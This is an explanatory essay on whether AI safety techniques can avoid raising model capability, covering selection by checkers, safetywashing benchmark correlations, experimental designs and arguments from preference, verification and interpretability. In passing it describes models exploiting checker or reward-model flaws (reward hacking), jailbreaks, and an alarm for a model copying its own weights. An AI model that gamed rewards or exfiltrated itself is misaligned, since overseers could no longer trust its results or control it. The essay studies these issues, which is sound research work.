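# Are there alignment techniques that cannot be repurposed to increase capability?

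## What would make a safety technique useless for building a stronger system?

AI safety researchers work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, through accident or misuse. They have developed methods for training systems to follow instructions, monitoring what they do and limiting what they know. Some of these methods have also made the systems better at ordinary work, so developers competing to build the most powerful models have adopted them. People who worry that powerful systems will arrive before anyone knows how to control them therefore have reason to ask whether any safety technique is free of this side effect. A developer who cared only about making models more powerful could study such a technique in full and gain nothing from it.

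Suppose a company's AI model writes computer programs, some of them faulty, and the company builds a checker that tests each program and holds back those that fail. A rival with no interest in safety could use the same checker to pick out good programs, by having a model write ten for each request and delivering one that passes.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, gives the condition under which this works. Let *p* be the probability that a single output is good, and *v* the probability that the checker classifies an output correctly, with the model's errors independent of the checker's. An output that passes is then good with probability *pv* / (*pv* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)). This is larger than *p* whenever *v* is above one half, so choosing among several samples with the checker's help beats taking a single sample. With *p* at 30% and *v* at 80%, the company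 that blocks failures delivers 24 good programs and 14 bad ones per hundred requests, and nothing for the other 62. The rival who picks from ten samples delivers about 63 good ones.

Real checkers can behave in the same way. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trained a small model as a checker and had it choose among sampled answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Its choices were right 73.8% of the time with 32 samples per problem and 79.0% with 128. When a general chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose instead, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.0%, so the extra samples helped only when the checker was good.

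### The stages of training

Safety techniques enter at different points in the making of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material and clean it, removing duplicates and often harmful content. In pretraining, they run a neural network over billions or trillions of these examples and use its errors to adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its nodes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet good at following instructions.

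Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or well-written answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The program takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score. No such program exists for open-ended helpfulness, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, trained on people's preferences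 between answers.

Developers then deploy the trained model with other software, which may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Some keep the weights private and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can continue training them.

### Capability, alignment and the unrestricted builder

Capability is how well a system performs across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding, planning and prediction, whatever people use it for. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "general capabilities" in a similar sense, to cover accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. It excludes the wider class of all mathematically definable tasks because no learning method outperforms every other across that whole class.

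In *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor points out that under a looser definition, where capability covers anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company, alignment research is part of capability research by definition. Every safety technique that a customer wanted would then count as a capability gain. The narrower definition leaves the question open, since a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may please its owner without being any better at algebra.

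An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system pursue intended goals or stay within intended limits. The broader term "safety technique" also covers methods that only limit or monitor a system, such as an output filter or an alarm. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to expect that alignment and capability can be separated. They note that philosophers have long distinguished moral virtues from intellectual ones, and that a quick-witted, knowledgeable agent need not be honest or kind. This does not show that the techniques for producing alignment and capability are equally distinct.

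The unrestricted builder is someone who wants the most capable system possible and accepts no limit on it for the sake of safety. This is an idealisation, since actual companies accept some limits and some of their customers pay for them. But it is useful as a test, because anything this builder gains from a technique is a gain in capability and doesn't depend on valuing safety.

### Knowing a technique and applying it

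Two quantities often go under one name in discussions of whether safety work "helps capabilities". One is what a builder gains by knowing a technique T, with his money, chips and time held fixed:

*G*(T) = best capability he can reach with T − best capability he can reach without T

The other is what happens to a particular system *m* when someone applies T to it:

*D*(T, *m*) = capability of *m* after T − capability of *m* before T

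*G* cannot fall below zero, although *D* can be positive or negative. A builder who learns of T can ignore it and follow any plan he already had, so his best plan can only stay the same or improve. Knowledge of a technique can therefore at best be inert, meaning that *G* is zero even for a builder who knows the technique fully. A technique can be detrimental, meaning that it lowers capability, only when someone applies it.

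The two quantities can point in opposite directions. In the programming example, the checker lowered the number of good programs per hundred from 30 to 24 when the company used it to block programs, and raised it to 63 when the rival used it to choose programs. A developer who measured only the effect of blocking would have concluded that the checker reduces capability and is useless to a rival. Conversely, a new checker may improve a system that has none but give nothing to a builder who already has one as good, so *G* depends on the state of the art at the time.

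Hendrycks and Mazeika do not distinguish *G* from *D*. They coined the term "capabilities externality" for a rise in general capability as a side effect of safety work, and they advise researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities" by recording its effect on scores such as image recognition accuracy. "Can be used" covers every use a builder might find, which is *G*, but the recommended measurement covers only one use on one system, which is *D*. An unchanged score suggests that this use does not increase capability, but other uses still might. Any way of measuring capability gains has to deal with this gap.

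### When a builder cannot simply ignore a technique

The argument that knowledge cannot hurt depends on the builder being free to set a technique aside, and a law can take that freedom away. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the misuse of alignment methods for censorship, describe Chinese rules of 2023 that require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly also requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer. A builder under such rules bears whatever loss the technique causes. Inventing the technique can even expose the builder to that loss, since a regulator can hardly demand a method that nobody has invented. Ball and Hackemann do not measure whether these particular rules weaken models at ordinary tasks, and training a model to refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre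 may not affect its ability at mathematics.

Learning whether a technique is useful also takes time. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The case for a negative alignment tax*, one reader distinguishes several meanings of "alignment tax", the term for what is given up to make a system aligned. One is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment detracts from a system's capability or usefulness. A builder who spends six months on a technique that turns out to be worthless to him has lost those months, and one who wrongly believes that it works may lose more. This loss is real, but it comes from misjudging the technique, and it shrinks once other people report that the technique does nothing for them.

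The hardest exception to dismiss arises when a builder starts from someone else's model. If the original developer left certain material out of the pretraining data, the builder inherits that restriction. Ball and Hackemann call this kind of change "fundamental" because a model cannot produce information that was absent from its pretraining unless later training or the user's prompt provides it. They consider changes made after pretraining shallower and note that others can train them away. The builder could avoid the restriction by training a new model, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Builders who can't afford that are worse off than they would be with an unrestricted copy of the same model, though the restricted copy may still be better than anything they could have made alone.

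### What a builder can take over

Safety work produces more than one thing that a builder could reuse. The most tangible is the trained artefact, a finished program or set of weights. The rival in the programming example needed only this, because he could run the checker without knowing how the company had made it.

He might instead use the method to train something new. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open project on training language models after pretraining, kept the mathematical objective of RLHF, a technique with roots in alignment research, but replaced the reward model with a check for correctness. Answers that passed earned a fixed reward, and all others earned zero. The change improved scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while performance on other tasks held steady. *Self-ReSET* (2026) has since applied the same kind of reward to safety. It rewards a reasoning model when a safety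 verifier classes its response as safe and the response is not a needless refusal.

Scientific insight from safety research can help people build stronger systems even if they use neither the artefacts nor the methods that came with it. AI safety researchers have long worried that a strong system will exploit flaws in whatever objective its makers set. RLHF made this worry concrete, because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a model in training can find answers that score well without being good. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents RLVR as an attempt to prevent this by rewarding only verifiably correct answers. An understanding of how training goes wrong thus contributed to a method for making models better at mathematics and code, and a builder could have used that understanding without adopting any safety measure.

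The last thing is trust, which has no technical use. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with the AI developer Anthropic because they felt that Anthropic's model was more secure than its competitors. Such sales help to pay for the next model. It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's growth they explain, since Kahn also writes that businesses choose its models largely because they perform better, above all at coding. *G* as defined above leaves out trust because it holds the builder's money fixed.

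### Method and target

*Tulu 3* and *Self-ReSET* both sample answers, check them, and reward the ones that pass, but *Tulu 3* rewards correct answers while *Self-ReSET* rewards safe, cooperative ones. Most safety techniques can be divided this way into a method and a target. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" and argue that whoever defines the intended values determines what the tools do. They fear that a censor will swap the target. An unrestricted builder can make the same swap to increase capability.

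We therefore have to judge the usefulness of the method and the target separately. A target can be useless to the builder while the method is useful, as when he replaces a safety verifier with a mathematics checker. Some targets themselves include capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that making a model more truthful can partly mean making it more accurate, which the builder wants anyway. Because *G* counts the best use he can find, one useful part makes it positive. A technique is inert only if neither its method nor its target adds anything to what he already has.

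Someone building a stronger system has no use for *Self-ReSET*'s verdict on whether a response is safe, and the paper's reward scheme has been available since *Tulu 3* at the latest. The newer part of the method trains a model to recover after its reasoning has taken an unsafe turn. That training would help the builder if it also taught models to recover from mistaken reasoning, but not if it worked only for unsafe reasoning.

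## How can one measure whether a technique raises capability?

An experiment could show whether the recovery training in *Self-ReSET* also helps a model correct ordinary mistakes. The simplest version records the model's safety and capability scores before and after the training. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers routinely report both scores and prefer work that improves only the safety score.

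Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that greater capability can make a system more careful but also more dangerous. Suppose a researcher starts from model A and can produce either model B, which is safer and equally capable, or model C, which is safer and more capable. B is a clear improvement, but C may not be, because its extra capability could do harm that the safety score doesn't measure. They call the relation between safety and capability the safety-capabilities balance, and they want safety research to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have. This standard is looser than inertness, because a method that raises safety a lot and capability a little improves the balance, even though an unrestricted builder would still gain from it.

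Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those in its training data. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and by how well they detected anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also detected anomalies better, so a researcher could report a gain in safety after merely training a better classifier. But some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy. They conclude that work on anomaly detection can improve the balance between safety and capability.

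### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of comparison to dozens of models and benchmarks to find out which safety benchmarks in practice measure capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

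Next they reduced each row to a single number with a standard method called principal component analysis. If *b*₁ to *b*₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores, its capabilities score is

*C* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂

The weights *w* are the same for every model and maximize the variance of *C* across models, subject to their squares adding up to one. *C* alone captured 70.8% of the variance in the table, because a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Scores ranged from 4.85 for the large Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat.

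Finally they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with *C*. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Two capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results were:

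| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| QuALITY | Right answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
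| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |
| WMDP, chemical security | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |

"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on honesty. Sycophancy, by contrast, got worse as models became more capable.

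WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A model scores worse the more questions it answers correctly. Stronger models therefore score worse, because they know more about most subjects, including these. Researchers use WMDP to evaluate methods, such as unlearning, for suppressing this knowledge.

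The choice of metric can determine the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers measure calibration with the Brier score and the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

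To see why, let *c* be the model's confidence in an answer, let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *a* be the proportion of right answers among all those with confidence *c*. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², and it splits into two parts:

average of (*c* − *y*)² = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The term with (*a* − *c*)² is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The term with *a*(1 − *a*), called refinement, shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475 (lower is better), and the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

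### From a correlation to a technique

Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but always 90% confident. Its Brier score is 0.33, of which 0.09 comes from overconfidence. A technique that lowers its stated confidence to 60% improves the score to 0.24 without changing any answers. Despite the 95.5% correlation, a better Brier score therefore doesn't show that a technique has raised accuracy.

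The same gap affects every figure in the table. A correlation across models compares systems that differ in size, training data and developer. We can write a model's safety score as *S* = *βC* + *u*, where *C* is its capability and *u* covers everything else that affects the score. The correlation depends on *β* and on how much *u* varies between models. A technique may raise *S* by changing *C*, *u* or both, and we cannot tell which from the correlation. The correlation therefore does not measure *D*, the effect of applying a technique to one model, and is even further from measuring *G*, the gain to a builder who is free to adapt the technique.

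Adversarial training illustrates both steps. Researchers train a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes, so that it learns to resist such attacks. Among image classifiers trained this way, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8% between accuracy and resistance to attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that the technique lowers accuracy on unaltered images and makes training considerably more expensive. These findings suggest that an unrestricted builder would have no use for it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika also report that other researchers had used it to improve the overall performance of language models. They regard this as a one-off gain with little room for more.

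Low correlations are just as easy to over-interpret. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 10% between safety and general capability. It reasonably concludes that greater capability does not by itself make models safer, but the low correlation does not show that making a model safer adds nothing to its capability. The paper measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment.

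Ren and colleagues were mainly judging benchmarks. They wanted researchers to use safety scores that nobody can raise simply by training a bigger model, and a correlation across models suits that purpose. They considered a rule that researchers should hold the model constant when comparing safety methods, but thought such rules too easy to ignore. In research on corrupted images, for example, early metrics controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

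### What the audits of 2026 add

More recent work suggests that the correlations can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' behaviour from unsafe ones. Under its official metric, scores correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they counted only how many of the safe records a model recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 on their first nine models.

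They also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. About a quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, but eight were different sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5, so their results may largely reflect what happens when a developer scales up the same training recipe.

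Wang and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign. It averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They caution that none of these results is causal, but the results suggest that differences between developers can account for part of a correlation across all models.

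The format of a test matters too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the results from 48. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often correlated weakly. Benchmarks tended to agree more when they shared a scoring format than when they shared a subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

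Most of the capability tests that Ren and colleagues used are multiple-choice, as are TruthfulQA and WMDP, so some of the strong correlations may come partly from the shared format. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench still correlated at 78.7% even though it uses free answers graded by a language model. Newer data from Desai and colleagues also support the older finding on hazardous knowledge. They included WMDP's 3,668 questions in a group of tests for unsafe behaviour, which had a strong negative correlation with capability.

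The safety score can also mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their designers defined in advance, while 79% reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures. It also notes that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. On R-Judge, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.690 on the official metric, which is better than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. A technique that only made a model more suspicious might therefore appear to improve safety without affecting capability, even though it made no one safer.

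### The same model with and without the technique

A more direct test is to apply the technique to one copy of a model and compare it with an untreated copy. *SEDATE* (2026) includes such a comparison for its safety method, which acts on a chosen set of a model's neurons. The comparison covers seven models and five tests unrelated to safety, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and summarisation.

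This design measures *D*. If capability rises, the technique is useful without modification to any builder without an equally good alternative. If capability falls, the technique is detrimental when used this way. If capability doesn't change, the experiment has only failed to detect an effect of this use on these models and tests.

If the technique involves extra training, a fair comparison gives the untreated copy the same amount of ordinary training. Otherwise, a gain may come from the training alone. If the technique uses extra computation when answering, as when a checker chooses among ten samples, the untreated copy should get the same amount of computation to use in some other way.

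Small effects are also hard to detect. A score of about 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a real gain of two points would be indistinguishable from noise. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.6 points. Giving both copies the same questions usually reduces it further.

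Automatic scoring can mistake a loss of capability for a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four fairly small models on harmless material and tested them after each pass through the data. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began answering safety questions with a single letter or word, and an automatic judge classed many of these incoherent replies as unsafe.

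A test can also make a technique seem to lower capability when it doesn't. In one test that Desai and colleagues later excluded, the instructions required a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52. A safety technique that changed how a model phrased its answers could lower its score for equally trivial reasons, so researchers need to read some of the answers as well as score them.

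### A team told to find a use

Estimating *G* requires looking for uses the inventors did not intend. Researchers could recruit several teams, give them all the same base model, budget and deadline, and ask them to build the most capable system they can. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also receive full details of the safety technique. If those teams did better by more than chance would explain, the technique would not be inert. If they did no better, the experiment would show only that they had found no detectable advantage with that much time and money.

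All the teams would need access to the best existing methods, because *G* depends on the state of the art. The organisers would also need to keep some tests back for the final comparison, because a team that tries many adaptations may find one that looks good only by luck. If a team tries 20 worthless adaptations, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

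Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest a method that takes far fewer resources, a questionnaire on which researchers describe, among other things, how their own work might speed up progress in general capabilities. In one sample answer, they suggest that Outlier Exposure, a way of training anomaly detectors on varied examples of unusual inputs, might contribute to active learning, in which a model's uncertainty helps decide which examples people should label next.

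Another sample answer concerns Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Its creators modified a popular software library to make the language model GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, so that their experiments would run in a reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this contribution minor, since other tools already offered similar speedups, but comparing agents with and without moral training would not have revealed it. The questionnaire's weakness is that it depends on the inventors, who may lack the skill or motive to find ways of raising capability that a competitor would find.

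### Uptake by capability researchers

One can record whether people who build powerful systems adopt the technique. They have a strong motive to find useful methods, and there are far more of them than any experiment could recruit. Evidence of adoption could come from published training recipes, shared code and papers that build on the technique. Human feedback is the best-known case of an alignment method that capability researchers took up.

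Adoption doesn't prove a gain in capability, because a company may add a safety technique to please customers or regulators. The evidence is much stronger if someone removes the technique from the recipe and finds that the system gets worse at ordinary tasks.

A lack of uptake is harder to interpret. Outlier Exposure appeared in 2019, and three years later Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that there had "not been much crossover to date" between anomaly detection and active learning. This might mean anomaly detection has little to offer active learning. But they also noted that active learning based on uncertainty was not very powerful at the time, so capability researchers had little reason to try to improve it. Companies may also use a method without disclosing it.

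### Why failing to find a use is weaker evidence

One confirmed use is enough to show that a technique is not inert, whereas a failed search covers only the uses that somebody tried. How much a failure should count depends on how good the search was. Let *π* be the probability, before the search, that a use exists, and *q* the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a failure, the probability that a use exists is

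*π*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *πq*)

Suppose *π*, the prior probability that a technique has a use that raises capability, is 50%. If a search had a 30% chance of finding such a use if one existed, failing to find one lowers the probability only to 41%. If the search had a 90% chance, failure lowers the probability to 9%. A confirmed use raises it to 100% in either case.

Nobody knows *q*, but researchers could estimate it by giving similar teams techniques with known capability uses and counting how often the teams rediscover those uses. The techniques would have to be obscure, because the teams would already know the uses of famous ones, and the success rate on obscure techniques might not carry over to new ones.

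Even a thorough search covers only the systems available at the time. Ren and colleagues found that some older benchmarks of resistance to adversarial inputs, which may once have measured something distinct, had come to correlate closely with general capability. For one of them, ANLI, the correlation was 81.5%. A technique's uses may also change as models and training methods do, so a search that found nothing would have to be repeated for each new generation of models.

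## Must every useful safety technique also help capability?

Such searches would be unnecessary if a general argument showed that every useful safety technique must also help an unrestricted builder. People have offered three arguments for this, based on what users prefer, what checkers can do and what it takes to understand a system. A fourth argument, about restrictions, supports the opposite conclusion.

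Ren and colleagues distrust this style of reasoning. They set out verbal arguments for and against several areas of safety research and often found a claim and its counterargument equally convincing. They also could not easily predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability. The arguments are still useful for deciding which features of a technique to examine in an experiment.

### People prefer competent help

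If aligning an AI system means training it to satisfy people's preferences, it also means training it to be competent, because people prefer a program that runs to one that crashes and a correct tax calculation to a wrong one. Satisfying all our preferences would take about the ability of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual work that people can. Ren and colleagues call this argument "Alignment as AGI".

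The argument fits much of actual practice. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that developers have used human feedback to train language models on summarisation, question answering and code generation, where "users prefer smarter models". Ren and colleagues measured a correlation of 62.1% between capability and scores on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes.

The best reply is that alignment need not mean satisfying every kind of preference. A contributor to *Alignment and capabilities* calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its designer intended. By that definition, an assistant that tries and fails is aligned but not very capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly separate moral from intellectual virtues. They suggest training models on lasting human values, such as friendship, instead of preferences about tasks.

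Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this distinction into mathematics. A capability is something of which more is always better. A propensity is a tendency, such as caution, and a system can have too much or too little of it for a given task. If *θ* is the strength of the propensity, they model the probability of success as

*P* = *A* · *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) · *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

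The limits *l* and *u* mark the ends of an ideal band, *a* sets how steeply success falls outside it, and *A* scales the curve so its peak is 1. If *u* is infinite, the second *σ* is always 1 and a higher *θ* always helps, which gives a standard model of capability.

One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, although both could calculate the averages.

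The reply has limits, because a technique that changes only what a model tends to do can still improve its performance on ordinary tasks. Making the reckless model in this example a little more cautious would raise its score, which an unrestricted builder would want. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities in six families of language models and found that models of similar capability performed differently because their propensities differed.

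Whether a safety technique also helps capability depends on the tasks the model is given. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish tasks that require a balanced disposition from tasks on which the disposition has no effect. Suppose a model has to choose the larger sum from a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101. Even a slight preference for red makes it fail, but the same preference does no harm in a geometry problem. Similarly, a model does worse on many ordinary tasks if it answers questions beyond its knowledge, so a technique that cured this habit would improve its performance. Very few ordinary tasks require a willingness to explain how to make nerve gas, so a technique that removed only that willingness would leave performance on them roughly unchanged.

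A participant in *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether AI systems naturally learn a concept of goodness, thinks that strategic skill and moral understanding tend to arrive together in practice. On this view, strategic skill can exist alone, as the game-playing program AlphaZero suggests, but the most efficient way to train a strategically skilled system now involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. If so, a system trained for capability learns moral concepts along the way, but it doesn't follow that work on a model's morals would make it a better strategist.

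### A checker can choose as well as block

The rival's use of the company's program checker suggests a general argument. Anything that can distinguish good outputs from bad ones can also be used to select or reward the good ones, so every safety technique that has to make this distinction includes a tool for increasing capability.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the gain from selection. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is right, *τ* the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then passes with probability *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the builder makes *N* independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, the probability that he submits a right answer is

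(*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the probability that at least one answer passes.

Suppose that 5% of attempts are right and the checker makes no mistakes. With 50 attempts, the builder gets a right answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 84%. Fifty attempts then succeed about 80% of the time, and no number of attempts can take the figure above 84%. Higher rates of false acceptance quickly reduce the gain:

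| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Success with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 1% | 84% | 80% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

The figures assume that every problem is equally hard, but real problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

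Hard problems also make a checker's verdict less reliable. If only 1% of attempts are right and a checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined answers that had passed a check, and a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

Asking several checkers may not help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language model judges. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that common ways of choosing among answers to mathematics problems stopped improving before 100 samples, even though the samples for nearly every problem included a right answer.

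The reply to the argument is that "good" means different things in the premise and the conclusion. A safety checker selects safe outputs, but the builder wants correct ones. Suppose that a filter for threats and abuse passes 98% of right answers to algebra problems and 98% of wrong ones. Then *τ* equals *f*, the share of accepted answers that are right is still *p*, and choosing from 50 attempts succeeds 5% of the time, the same as making one attempt. An alarm for rare events, such as a model trying to copy its own weights, would be just as useless for choosing between algebra answers. A program that checks formal proofs, by contrast, accepts almost no wrong ones, so it is valuable to anyone who wants a system that can prove theorems.

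Verdicts on safety and correctness will seldom be completely independent. If the filter also rejected some gibberish, it might pass 99% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Selecting answers with it would then raise the success rate from 5% to 5.2%, which is a real gain, but hardly any builder would use the filter for that.

A similar condition applies to training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with a checker that makes mistakes. In their model, accuracy rises if *J* = *τ* − *f* is positive, stays the same if it is zero and falls if it is negative. They also trained a small model to write Python programs, corrupting the rewards by varying amounts. As predicted, accuracy on new problems switched from rising to falling at about *J* = 0.

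A moderately unreliable checker may therefore be more useful for training than for selection. False acceptances limit what selection can achieve, whereas in Rad and colleagues' model they only slow learning. But their model assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Real checkers have particular blind spots, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, warn that a model in training may learn to exploit them instead of solving the task. Such training also has nothing to reinforce if the model being trained never produces a right answer.

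In some experiments, models from the Qwen2.5 family improved on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, when researchers rewarded their answers at random. If this were a real gain in ability, a safety checker could help developers make a model more capable even if the checker's verdicts were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to problems that had leaked into the models' pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave no reliable gain and inverted ones quickly made the model worse. In *Spurious Rewards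 Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) located layers in such models that retrieve memorised answers after training on meaningless rewards. The apparent exception thus supports the reply, because the model learned something new only when the reward tracked success at the task.

### Understanding a system well enough to restrain it

The argument from understanding is that people must understand how a system works to restrain it reliably, and that anyone who understands a system that well can also improve it. The argument applies most directly to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

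*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how interpretability research might raise capability. Olah, an interpretability researcher, expects that better tools would let developers design systems deliberately, knowing why their models work and how to improve them, instead of trying many techniques and keeping the ones that score well. Because of this possibility, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports the research but urges interpretability researchers to share any insight that could significantly advance capability only privately, among people who promise not to use it that way. Both posts describe what successful research could make possible, but neither shows that it must raise capability.

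Neither premise holds in general. Some restraints require little understanding of the system. A company can cut off a model's internet access without knowing anything about its weights. Understanding matters more when a restraint has to be precise, such as when a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of one virus but keep the rest of its knowledge of biology. The argument is therefore stronger for precise restraints than for crude ones.

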